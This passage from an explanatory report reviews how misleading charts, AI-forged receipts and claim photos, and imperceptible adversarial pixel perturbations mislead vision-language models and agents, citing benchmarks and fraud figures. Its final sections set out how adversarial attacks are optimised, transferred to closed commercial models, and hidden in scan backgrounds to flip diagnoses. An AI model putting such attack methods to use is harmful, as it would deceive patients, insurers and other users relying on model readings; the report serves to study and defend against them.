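The results of the team's two studies also differ. In 2025, stretching or squashing the chart significantly affected nine of ten models, but in 2026 the researchers found a significant effect on only one. The second study tested mostly different models, but both included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aspect ratio, inverted axes and truncated axes all significantly affected its answers in the first study, but none did in the second. The researchers had expanded the benchmark in between, so a model that resists a misleading design in one set of charts may not resist it in another.

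### Deceived or merely confused

A model can get a misleading chart wrong because the design suggested a particular false conclusion or because the chart was hard to read. Chen and colleagues separate these cases in Misleading ChartQA, a set of 3,026 multiple-choice questions covering 21 ways a chart can mislead. In each question, one wrong option matches the false conclusion the design suggests. Experts wrote the first questions, GPT-4o produced variations, and human reviewers removed faulty ones.

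The researchers tested 16 models on a sample of 605 questions. The best, InternVL2.5-78B, answered 47.95% correctly. GPT-4o answered 34.9% correctly and chose the trap 38.4% of the time, while a model guessing at random would choose it about 25% of the time. Accuracy close to chance, like the average in Tonglet's first experiment, may mean that a model is following the false impression with some consistency rather than guessing.

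How often models chose the trap answer depended on the chart's design. When scales ran in an unusual direction, 67% of answers were the trap, 24% were correct and 9% were wrong in some other way. When marks were out of proportion to the data, 19% of answers were the trap and 41% were wrong in some other way, so most of those errors did not come from the intended illusion. Misleading ChartQA has no honest versions of its charts, so its results can't show how many of the other errors would have happened without the misleading design.

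Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues combine the two approaches, comparing each misleading chart with an honest version and checking whether the model gives the intended wrong answer. In ChartAttack, an AI system redraws an honest chart with one or more misleaders but leaves the data unchanged. Across 19 models, average accuracy fell by 17.2 points on charts from PlotQA and by about 12 points on ChartQA and another collection, ChartX. The next table shows some of the PlotQA results.

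| Misleader | Fall in accuracy, points | Correct answers that became the intended wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Too many stacked layers | 41.5 | 20.0% |
| 3D effects | 30.6 | 10.7% |
| Inverted axis | 19.4 | 15.6% |
| Needless logarithmic scale | 18.8 | 6.9% |
| Dual axis | 1.4 | 10.9% |
| Bad colour scale | −0.4 | 1.2% |

With inverted axes, many of the models' errors were the ones the distortion was meant to cause. 3D effects seem mostly to make values hard to read. On ChartQA they lowered accuracy by 55.1 points but changed only 4.2% of correct answers to the intended wrong one. This may explain why 3D did so little harm in VisDeception. Comparing two slices of a tilted pie requires only a rough judgement, whereas reading a value from a 3D bar requires lining its top up with an axis. Dual axes barely changed average accuracy, but they turned some correct answers into the intended wrong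 ones, so other answers must have improved to offset those losses.

More accurate models usually lost more points. The 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL-3.5 lost 15.8 points, while the 38-billion-parameter version lost 26.6. The larger model had more correct answers to lose, and the researchers report that larger versions generally lost a smaller share of theirs. A model that loses more points may therefore still be harder to mislead.

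These falls probably overstate the risk from an average badly designed chart, because the researchers kept only questions that at least two of three older models had answered correctly with an honest chart and wrongly with a misleading one. But careless design could do nearly as much damage as a deliberate attempt to deceive. InternVL-3.5-14B lost 22.7 points when the researchers picked suitable misleaders at random, compared with 25.3 when the AI system chose them.

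Misleading charts deceived people too. In a study with 48 participants, those who saw honest charts answered 88.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 71.9% for those who saw the misleading versions.

Training a model on misleading charts helped only with misleading charts from the same dataset. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, on misleading charts made from PlotQA raised its accuracy on misleading PlotQA test charts from 41.7% to 52.2%, with gains for every misleader. On ChartX, its accuracy fell for nine of ten misleaders. Its accuracy on honest charts also fell, by about 11 points on PlotQA, 12 on ChartQA and 24 on ChartX. For someone who mostly receives honest charts, the fine-tuned model would be worse than the original.

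### Why a visible axis may not help

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating the Mirage* that models tend to follow the overall picture, such as the slope of a line or the relative heights of bars, and give too little weight to the numbers on the axis. The high trap rate for reversed scales fits this explanation.

Tonglet's team asked one model, InternVL2.5-8B, to write out the numbers behind misleading charts. For charts with truncated axes, 81% of the resulting tables were correct, although the 19 models tested had answered only about a quarter of the questions on such charts correctly. Extracting the numbers was therefore not the main obstacle with truncated axes. For charts with inverted axes, only 15% of the tables were correct, because the design led the model to misread individual values. Asking for the numbers first may thus help more with truncated axes than with inverted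 ones.

The team also had three models explain their reasoning on 30 misleading charts each. The charts' misleading features caused 47 of the 58 wrong answers, and faulty arithmetic caused the other 11.

Newer models score higher on both misleading and honest charts, but the gap between the two scores is still above 30 points. Tonglet and colleagues report that GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions on misleading charts correctly and 89.5% of those on honest charts. (They name GPT-4.1 instead in the text, but the results table has GPT-5.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the older models, scored 39.9% and 71.8%. Many of the honest and misleading charts are not paired, so some of the gap may come from harder questions about the misleading ones.

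### Asking a model whether a chart is misleading

A user might avoid the problem by asking directly whether a chart has a misleading design. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All three did well on most questions about honest charts, often better than the general public. The researchers then showed them 2,855 charts from Misleading ChartQA and 285 corrected ones. They defined each misleader in the prompt and asked the model to list all that applied, or return an empty list if none did.

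The models were inconsistent at naming the right misleader, and they also reported many that were not there. On the 285 corrected charts, Claude listed 250 false misleaders, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 625, or about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2 per chart. Because one chart can attract several false reports while another gets none, these averages don't show what share of charts were wrongly flagged. Some of the reports are debatable. The most common false report overall was that text or marks were too small, which depends on the screen and the reader's eyesight. Even so, a checker that reports this many problems in good charts gives an editor little help in picking out the bad ones.

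Claude named misleaders more accurately than the other two models but had the lowest score on the questions about honest charts. That score may be somewhat too low, because the marking program could count a correct answer as wrong when Claude discussed every option at length. The results still suggest that a model's skill at reading charts is a poor guide to how well it can identify what makes a chart misleading.

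### Is a chart with readable axes deceptive?

Some people would object that a chart with clearly labelled axes cannot be deceptive, because it contains all the information a reader needs and anyone who draws the wrong conclusion has been careless. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues deliberately kept the correct answer recoverable in their misleading charts, so a careful enough reader could in principle have avoided every error.

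An unusual axis is not a fault in itself. Blood pressure in living patients is never close to zero, and an axis starting at zero could make a worthwhile fall from 150 to 144 almost invisible. Lo and colleagues also found that some designers added visual cues to prevent a misreading but still produced a misleading chart. A truncated axis is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

However, readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a chart even when they could work out the right one. In the ChartAttack study, people who saw misleading charts scored 16 points lower, although the data had not changed. On CALVI and CHARTOM, people's accuracy was about 40 points lower on the misleading charts. An editor who wants to know what readers will take away from a chart needs to consider these errors, whoever is to blame. The same applies to a model that summarises the chart for someone who never sees it.

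Whether a design misleads also depends on the question the reader is trying to answer. A truncated axis does little harm to someone who needs the exact value of one bar, and may even make that value easier to read, but it can mislead someone who judges by eye how much larger one bar is than another. A useful check identifies the false conclusion a design encourages, not just a feature such as an axis that starts at 140.

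Some charts mislead by leaving out data, which a model cannot recover from the image even if the axes are readable. For example, a chart may show only the months that suit its author and label them all accurately. The right response to a question about the whole year may then be that the chart does not contain enough information. The 19 models in Tonglet's first experiment scored only 10.5% on such selective charts.

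### Questions about appearance

The second objection is that the questions in some of these tests are about how a chart looks, yet the tests count a changed answer as an error. Whether the difference between two bars is "a little" or "a lot" has no single correct answer, because a 4% fall may be trivial in a company's sales but important in a medical trial.

This is a weakness of Tonglet's second experiment, which has no correct answers and measures only whether the ratings change. A change shows that the chart's design influenced the model's judgement, but not which rating was better. If a model underrated the difference on the untruncated chart, its rating of the truncated one might even be closer to a sensible answer.

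VisDeception fixes the correct option in advance. One chart compares the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool, which differ by about 15%, and the scoring program counts option 3 of 7 as correct. Someone else could reasonably draw the boundaries between options elsewhere, which would change the Deception Score. This problem affects the inverted-axis results less, because calling an increase a decrease is wrong wherever the line between a slight and a moderate increase falls.

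Tests with factual answers avoid the objection. ChartAttack and many CHARTOM questions ask for a number or category that follows from the data, and misleading charts still reduce accuracy. However, such tests also count errors from charts that are merely hard to read, as the results for 3D effects show. Findings therefore deserve the most confidence when both kinds of test agree. They agree on inverted axes, which reverse judgements in VisDeception, lead models to choose trap answers in Misleading ChartQA and produce the intended errors in ChartAttack. The evidence is much weaker for stretched charts, which change how steep a trend looks without changing any value, because the two studies that tested them on a large scale disagree.

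## What happens when AI systems act on business and financial figures?

Li and colleagues measured the fall of more than 34 points in correct form submissions using MisVisAgentBench, a benchmark published in October 2026. It has 140 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ only in the chart on the dashboard. The researchers began with 508 misleading charts, mostly from the collections by Mahbub's and Chen's teams. They kept those that could plausibly affect a decision and still let a careful reader find the right answer.

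In tasks that imitate office work, an agent may have to decide which region gets priority, whether a case is high-risk, how much capacity to plan for, or whether the evidence supports a broad claim. One available action is correct according to the data, another matches the false impression the chart gives, and a third is a valid entry that does not settle the decision.

The misleaders include more than distorted axes and shapes. In 34 pairs, the plotted values contradict or do not support a claim in a label or callout, and in 26 the chart shows only a convenient selection of the data.

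### From a bar chart to a submitted form

In one task, the agent must send the largest source of a city's water to an escalated review. On the misleading chart, groundwater has the tallest bar but a printed value of 29.8%. Surface water has a shorter bar and a printed value of 41.2%, so surface water is the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.7 took seven actions:

1. It opened the dashboard.
2. It opened the form, commenting that the labels did not match the bar heights and that it would trust the labels.
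3. It selected groundwater, giving the tallest bar as its reason.
4. It compared the two percentages and changed the selection to surface water.
5. It selected surface water again.
6. It selected surface water a third time.
7. It submitted the form.

The agent's comment in step 2 was right, but its next selection was wrong, so an agent's written explanation is weak evidence of what it will do next. If the agent had submitted the form after step 3, the request would have named the wrong source. Li and colleagues chose this run to illustrate a recovery, so it does not show how often agents correct themselves.

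In another task, cases are falling according to the chart's title, but the plotted cases rise from roughly 1,000 to 2,900. Eight of the thirteen agents submitted the choice that matched the title.

### How often the agents chose wrongly

Li and colleagues report each agent's success rate with honest charts and with misleading ones, and the share of tasks it completed correctly with both. They also calculate the share of its successes with honest charts that became failures with misleading ones. The table's last column includes only the failures in which the agent submitted the choice the chart suggested.

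| Agent | Success, honest chart | Success, misleading chart | Correct both times | Successes lost | Lost to the suggested choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 49.3% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% | 45.0% | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
| Average of 13 agents | 77.4% | 43.2% | 39.6% | 48.9% | 43.7% |

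Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate with honest charts but lost nearly half of those successes. Across the thirteen agents, success with honest charts had almost no correlation with the share of successes they kept (r = −0.07). A company can therefore learn little about how an agent will handle bad dashboards from its performance on well-made ones.

Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 85 honest versions but failed the misleading versions of 37 of them. Its overall success rate fell by less than 16 points because it also succeeded on 15 misleading versions after failing the honest ones. Comparing only the two success rates therefore makes it look the most robust.

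Across all the agents, 689 pairs went from success to failure when the chart became misleading, and only 67 went the other way. Some of these changes are probably random, but chance cannot explain most of the difference.

In 616 of the 689 failures (89%), the agent submitted the choice the chart suggested. It submitted the irrelevant option in 25 and ran out of steps in 48. Li and colleagues conclude that misleading charts redirect agents rather than disrupt them at random. That is plausible, but an agent that had merely misread the chart would also have had little reason to pick the irrelevant option. Some of the 616 failures may therefore reflect ordinary confusion.

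The misleading charts rarely slowed the agents enough for a supervisor to notice. They added an average of 0.2 steps per task, and only 94 of the 1,820 pairs took at least two extra steps.

These results don't give an error rate for ordinary dashboards, because the researchers selected charts that were likely to mislead. The agents could click, select and submit, but unlike some current systems, they couldn't crop the chart or run code on it. Such tools roughly doubled Claude Fable 5.1's score on Chartography, so newer agents that have them may do better.

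### Warnings and written policies

The simplest defence is to warn the agent. Li and colleagues told six agents that the dashboard might contain a misleading chart and that they should check the axes, scales, labels and values. Average success was 76.4% with honest charts and 40.8% with misleading ones. The warning raised the latter to 45.6%, recovering less than 5 of the nearly 36 percentage points lost. GPT-5.5 improved substantially, but several agents changed little or got worse. The researchers gave the warning only with misleading charts, so they could not tell whether it would also make agents distrust honest ones.

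They then tried a seven-point written checking policy with GPT-5.4, running in an agent framework called CUGA. Among other things, the policy required the agent to identify the exact comparison it needed, inspect the axes, units and legends, and follow the printed numbers if they conflicted with the visual impression.

With the policy, the agent succeeded on 60 of 140 tasks with misleading charts, up from 57. Twenty failures became successes and 17 successes became failures, which is consistent with chance. Success on honest charts rose from 112 to 116 of 140 tasks, so the gap between honest and misleading charts widened slightly, from 39.3 to 40.0 percentage points. The framework added the policy to every task, but nothing forced the agent to carry out the checks. A company that relies on a similar policy would need a way to confirm that the agent has followed it.

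### Distorted graphs in company reports

Companies choose how to draw the graphs in their own annual reports, and they benefit if the results look good. Accounting researchers usually measure the distortion with the graph discrepancy index, which Mather, Mather and Ramsay (2005), in *An investigation into the measurement of graph distortion in financial reports*, trace back to Tufte's lie factor. If a is the percentage change in the size of the drawn bars and b is the percentage change in the data, then

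graph discrepancy index = 100 × (a/b − 1)

The fraction a/b is the lie factor, which is 1 for an accurate graph, so the index is zero. A positive index means the graph exaggerates the change, and an index of −50 means the graph shows only half the change.

In an example from the Journal of Accountancy, an amount rises 1.96%, from $204 to $208, but the bars showing it go from 4.1 cm to 8.25 cm tall, a rise of 101.2%. The journal puts the index at 5,064. The axis starts at $200, so the bars show only the last $4 and $8 of the two amounts.

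A graph can have a high index without seriously misleading readers. If sales grow by 0.1% and the bars grow by 0.5%, the index is 400, but few readers would notice the difference. If sales grow by 50% and the bars by 150%, the index is only 200, yet the exaggeration is obvious. The index is undefined when the data don't change, because its formula divides by that change. Mather and colleagues argue that researchers had paid little attention to these mathematical properties, even though much of the literature depends on the index.

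Burgess, in *The effects of graphical distortion of accounting information on financial judgements*, cites studies that found distorted graphics in 18 to 51% of corporate annual reports. The range is wide and the reports predate today's AI tools, but the figures suggest that an AI system reading annual reports will regularly encounter distorted graphs.

Auditors offer some protection, since a US auditing standard that Burgess points to requires them to make sure graphs are not materially inconsistent with the financial statements. An inconsistency is material if it would change a reader's judgement, so whether a graph meets the standard depends partly on how people respond to it.

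For years, researchers had studied the graphs companies drew more than how readers reacted to them. Beattie and Jones (2002), in *Measurement distortion of graphs in corporate reports*, pointed out that nobody yet knew whether the usual levels of distortion affected users' perceptions, and ran an experiment to find out. *Does Graph Design Matter To CPAs And Financial Statement Readers?* describes considerable evidence that distorted graphs influence judgements. The accountants and readers surveyed for that paper wanted standards for financial graphs and agreed that auditors should help check them.

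### Can models tell which company charts are misleading?

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must file a long document describing its business and finances. *IPO-Mine* (Galarnyk, Nandi and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 109,000 of these filings and amendments, containing about 17,000 charts. Three people rated each of 1,185 charts from 1 (highly accurate) to 5 (highly misleading). Charts from finance, insurance and real estate companies had the worst average rating, 3.01, compared with 2.48 for the whole sample.

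Five models then rated the same charts, first directly and again after reasoning through features that often mislead, such as axes, scaling and perspective.

| Charts | People | Models, direct rating | Models, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 2.48 | 2.61 | 2.51 |
| 3D bar charts | 3.47 | 3.13 | 3.56 |
| 3D pie charts | 3.24 | 2.48 | 3.85 |
| Truncated axis | 2.89 | 2.85 | 3.44 |
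| Dual axis | 2.47 | 3.00 | 2.49 |

With reasoning, the models' overall average rating almost exactly matched the human average, but large differences remained for particular designs. The models had rated 3D pies too leniently, and with reasoning they rated them too harshly. Their direct ratings of truncated axes were already close to people's, and reasoning made them harsher. One explanation is that the prompt drew attention to known flaws, and the models penalised those flaws without judging how much they distorted each chart.

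The models also disagreed with each other. Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B's ratings averaged 2.03 and GPT-5.2's averaged 3.08, so an investor could receive quite different warnings about the same filing depending on the model. A model whose average matches people's may disagree with them about individual charts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### Reading financial charts

*FinChart-Bench* (Shu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can read financial charts as published. It contains 7,016 questions, written with the help of GPT-4.1, about 1,200 charts from company presentations given between 2015 and 2024. People checked every question and corrected wrong answers.

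The best of the 25 models tested did well when they could choose from fixed answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 97.9% of true-or-false questions and 92.2% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Scores were much lower on questions that required a calculation, where Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 63.6%, followed closely by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answers had to match exactly, so a model that slightly misread an unlabelled bar got no credit. These scores are therefore not comparable with the relaxed accuracy reported for ChartQA.

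The models did better when the chart printed its values. They struggled with ordinary bar and line charts, where they had to line up a mark with the axis. Shu and colleagues kept only complete, clear, high-resolution images, so the models could do worse on charts in a typical slide deck.

Newer financial benchmarks include more specialised material. *FinMTM* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 11,133 question–answer pairs in Chinese and English, some in multi-turn conversations. The models had trouble with fine visual detail, long contexts and complex agent tasks. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on CFMME* (2026) adds shareholding diagrams and candlestick charts, which show how a share price moved within each period.

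Checking an AI system's first answer helps, but many errors get through. In *AgentFinVQA*, Narayanan and Raza (2026) built a system that plans how to inspect a chart, transcribes its text, matches the legend to the colours and then answers the question. A second call to the model confirms or revises the answer. On FinMME, a benchmark of about 11,000 financial questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.6% alone and 71.2% within this system.

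Narayanan and Raza suggest that human analysts review the revised answers first, which make up about 19% of the total. Of the revised answers, 55.6% were completely correct, compared with 68.2% of the confirmed ones. By these figures, about three quarters of all imperfect answers were in the confirmed group, so an analyst who reviewed only the revisions would miss most of the errors. The checking step was least likely to detect misunderstood questions, confused legends and misread values, which together caused nearly two thirds of Gemini's failures.

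### Financial decisions remain untested

No study appears to have directly tested whether a misleading graph changes an AI system's decision to buy a share, approve a loan or value a company. MisVisAgentBench measures actions, but Li and colleagues report no separate results for financial decisions. The financial benchmarks measure answers, and IPO-Mine measures ratings. A model might call a graph misleading and still overvalue the company, or it might miss the distortion but be unaffected because it took its figures from a table.

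The effect could be smaller than in MisVisAgentBench because company filings usually contain the numbers behind a graph, often in machine-readable form, and a careful system can check the graph against them. But Galarnyk and colleagues note that filings for a share sale often exceed 500,000 tokens, a length at which models become unreliable. A system that reads only a summary and its graphs would be unable to make that check.

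A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could give a system two versions of a filing that differ only in how one graph is drawn, and compare how much it invests or lends in each case.

### Forged receipts and claim photographs

A reader can usually recover the true figures from a distorted graph, but may not be able to do so from a forged receipt. Reading the receipt more accurately does not prevent the fraud. If a generated restaurant bill shows a total of $84, a model can read that total correctly and the company will still pay for a meal that nobody ate.

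Many payments depend on photographs of cheques, receipts and damaged cars or buildings. The law firm Debevoise warns in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) that models such as Google's Gemini 3 can now fabricate these images convincingly. AI agents have also begun to process expense reports at mid-sized firms, according to PYMNTS's *How AI Agents Are Automating Expense Reports and Saving Travelers Time* (2026), so one AI system may approve a receipt that another generated.

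The best-documented insurance figures come from Aviva, a large British insurer. Ward reports in *Aviva stops 'record levels of claims fraud' as AI is abused* that the company found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025. Aviva has seen a growing number of claims backed by AI-generated images and altered documents, especially in motor insurance. Insurance Business' *Aviva detects record £233 million in fraud* describes fabricated accident scenes and pictures of damage.

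However, the £233 million covers every kind of claims fraud that Aviva detected, including customers who exaggerated genuine losses. The value of detected motor fraud rose by 39%, but Insurance Times links this to more high-value attempts to inflate claims. The record total is also difficult to compare with earlier years because, as eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) points out, it includes the Direct Line brands that Aviva bought in July 2025. All the figures come from Aviva's own analysis of its claims and applications (Aviva, 2026).

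*AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, changes the meaning of the £233 million figure. Its AI-generated summary attributes the whole sum to fraudsters' use of AI. The entry also treats the sum as a financial loss, although Aviva had caught these claims. The OECD tells readers not to report the database's contents as its official view.

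Insurers elsewhere describe a similar problem. *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that Australian insurers believe their defences have not kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork. Executives at a conference in Las Vegas gave the same warning about AI-generated claims, according to *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up* (Insurance Business, 2026). These accounts are good evidence that the industry is worried, but they don't show what share of claims is forged.

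### How far to trust the vendors' figures

The most striking figures on fake receipts come from companies that sell expense and invoice software. In June 2026, Emburse published *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense Receipts* (2026). Its British release, *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate* (2026), put the figure at 29%. Trade publications repeated the American figure, as in O'Bannon's *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense Receipts* (2026). Gaetano's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026) reported that AI had overtaken templates from dubious websites as the most common way to fake a receipt. Press coverage does not make the survey more reliable, and Emburse benefits if employers fear expense fraud.

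The wording of a survey can also inflate a result. Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software, surveyed 750 US finance professionals. According to *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (Lagonsin, 2026), 70% said their organisation had experienced an attempted payment fraud in the past two years "or could not rule one out". The 70% could therefore include respondents who knew of no attempt. It also covers all attempted payment fraud, whether or not AI was used.

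Even an accurate survey of employees would not show how many receipts are forged. Suppose that 1,000 employees each submit 50 receipts a year, and 400 of the employees forge one receipt each. Then 40% of employees have committed fraud, but only 400 of the 50,000 receipts, or 0.8%, are forged.

When forgeries are this rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong, as with the journal's image check. A detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag 2,840 of these receipts (5.7%), about seven times the number actually forged. A vendor's count of suspicious receipts is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor also publishes the detector's specificity on genuine documents like those it will process.

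Flagging genuine evidence as fake harms honest claimants. *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports this concern from Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at a British loss-adjusting firm. An insurer that distrusts all photographs because some are forged may reject claims for real damage.

There also appears to be no paired test of AI agents that approve expenses or claims. Such a test would submit genuine and forged versions of the same document and record which ones the agent approved. Surveys and fraud totals don't measure how often agents accept forgeries. For now, a company can rely less on the image by matching each receipt to a card payment or asking the merchant to confirm it.

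## Can changes too small to see alter what a model reads?

A misleading chart can fool people and models alike. A pixel perturbation leaves a person's reading intact and changes only the model's, because the attacker picks thousands of tiny changes for their combined effect on the model. Researchers measure the risk as the largest change in output that anyone can cause within the perturbation budget:

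maximise L(x + δ), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here x is the image, δ is the set of changes, ε is the limit on those changes, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Jain and colleagues call an attack targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, and untargeted if the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

### Why tiny changes add up

An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image encoders, contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose a very simple model multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the results, and labels a scan abnormal if the total is above zero. The values run from 0 to 1, and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.01. Moving one value by 1/255, a single grey level, shifts the total by about 0.00004. But if every value moves by one grey level in whichever direction raises the total, the shifts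 add up:

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Many classifiers use a logistic function to convert the total to a probability. In these, an increase of 5.9 in the total can take a scan from a 5% probability of being abnormal to 95%.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01, random changes typically shift the total by 0.015, about 388 times less. Real models are not linear, but they behave roughly linearly when the changes are very small.

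*Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on questions about photographs. When each pixel value could change by at most 4/255 of its range, deliberately chosen changes cut the model's accuracy from 63.1% to 42.8%, while random noise within the same limit made almost no difference. The attack used only the image, so an attacker would not need to know the user's question in advance.

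Accuracy fell by 21.4 points on questions about how objects relate, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana, and by 15.7 points on questions about the objects themselves. A gap remained when the researchers used only images with equal numbers of both kinds of question. Chart reading depends heavily on relations, such as which of two lines is higher, so charts might be more vulnerable than photographs. The study did not include charts.

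### Attacking a model from outside

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. Anyone can download an open model, so an organisation that uses one should assume that attackers have this access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their main commercial models private, but an attacker can still use open models to make an image that may also mislead a private one. This is called a transfer attack. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues compare, 36 assume no inside access, 16 assume white-box access, and the rest assume partial access or test several levels of access.

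An attack built on one model often fails on another because the two models rely on different parts of an image. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared the 20% of patches that mattered most to LLaVA with the 20% that mattered most to CLIP, the type of encoder inside LLaVA. They divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in either set and got an average of 0.112, close to the 0.111 or so expected from two random selections. An attack that disturbs a similar encoder can therefore transfer only if it also affects the parts of the image that the other model uses for its answer.

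### What counts as a success

By the usual measure, attacks on commercial models now often succeed. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (August 2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues tested five of these models on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. They altered one photograph in each pair to make the model describe the other, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeded 81.2% of the time on Gemini 3.7 Flash, 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. The average was 66.7%, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method.

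The researchers had each model describe both the altered photograph and the target. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of at least 0.5 counted as a success. A description can reach 0.5 by naming the right main subject, even if it misses many of the details.

*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the results depend on that threshold. The study also used 1,000 pairs of photographs and a budget of 16/255, and scored the same results at four thresholds.

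| Similarity required | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.4% | 84.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.5% | 50.8% | 76.8% |
| 0.7 | 26.8% | 32.5% | 58.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.8% | 4.0% | 12.1% |

Across the commercial models tested, the attack's success rate ranged from 44.5% to 76.8% at the usual threshold and from 3.3% to 15.0% at the strictest. The strictest threshold, 0.9, may understate the attack's success, since two accurate descriptions of the same photograph could score lower if they cover different details. A simpler check on 100 pairs used up to three keywords from each target's description. GPT-5.4 mentioned at least one keyword in 73% of cases and all of them in 20%.

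Success rates rise again if any wrong description counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues achieved 81.7% on GPT-5.4 by that measure, with an average budget of only 8/255. Their method and photographs differ from Yuan's, so this is not a controlled comparison, but causing any error is plausibly easier than causing a chosen one. Any error may be enough to get a suspicious image past a screening tool. Making a model read 150 as 144 requires control over the answer, and the rate of wrong descriptions is a poor guide to how often that would work.

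Asking the model to reason first didn't help. With reasoning switched on, the success rate at the 0.5 threshold changed by less than three points on each of the three models in the table. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the visual evidence before reasoning begins.

In a smaller test on the same three models, average success rose with the budget, from 4.0% at 4/255 to 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The 4/255 budget, which did serious damage to LLaVA, had almost no effect through transfer.

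### From photographs to charts

None of these transfer rates comes from charts. Yuan and colleagues say they did not design their method for line drawings or screenshots full of text, and they tested descriptions rather than answers to questions. The 66.7% average is therefore not an estimate of how often an attacker could change a value a model reads from a chart.

A paired test could measure that directly. Researchers would show a model the trial's original chart, then a perturbed copy, then a copy with random noise of the same size, and ask each time for the drug group's final blood pressure. They would count all new errors, and separately count those that matched the attacker's chosen value.

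Some ways of reading a chart should be hard to attack. Suppose a chart has a black line (value 0) on a white background (value 255), and an attack can change each pixel by at most 16 levels. Every line pixel stays at 16 or below and every background pixel at 239 or above, so a program that looks for dark pixels will find the line in the same place. Models that measure charts with code may therefore be safer than models that estimate values directly from the image, although a perturbation could still cause them to measure the wrong line. Heat maps are more vulnerable, because a change of 16 levels may be enough to turn one shade into the next.

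### Perturbed scans

Medical images have had more direct tests. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* includes 34,863 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Under an attack with a budget of 4/255, the accuracy of Gemma 4, a general open model from Google, fell from 76.4% to 17.4%. MedGemma, a Gemma model adapted for medicine, fell from 85.9% to 74.1%. In one example, MedGemma correctly located a cloudy area at the base of the left lung, but after the attack it placed the area in the right lung, though it still identified a catheter.

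The attack had less effect on a second medical test, where each question came with a detailed written case. MedGemma's accuracy fell only from 26.9% to 25.5%. Models scored about as well on this test without any image, so attacking the image could do little to lower their scores.

Even a doctor who looks closely at the diseased area may find nothing wrong, because the changes can be elsewhere in the scan. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) altered only parts of a scan outside the region relevant to the diagnosis, with a budget of 16/255. In one case, a model that had reported a possible brain tumour described the altered MRI scan as normal. In another, the reading changed from a possible growth of pigment cells in the skin to a suspected melanoma.

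A judge model scored how well each attack produced a false but plausible diagnosis. The full method, which also uses misleading text, scored 0.74 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With image changes alone, the scores were 0.47 and 0.26. These scores are useful for comparing attacks, but they don't measure the share of patients a model would misdiagnose. On a separate measure that combines effect and image quality, the paper's text gives 0.225 as the best earlier attack's score on GPT-5, but its results table lists an earlier attack at 0.330, so the text overstates the new method's lead.

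Cropping the scan to the relevant region would remove changes that lie only in the background. However, someone has to know where to crop, and the surroundings sometimes matter to the diagnosis.

Changes of 16 grey levels may well be visible on a scan, too. Three medical interns rated how well the attacks preserved image quality (higher is better). The background attack averaged 3.5, while an earlier version of Jia's method averaged 1.5.

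### Cleaning up the image

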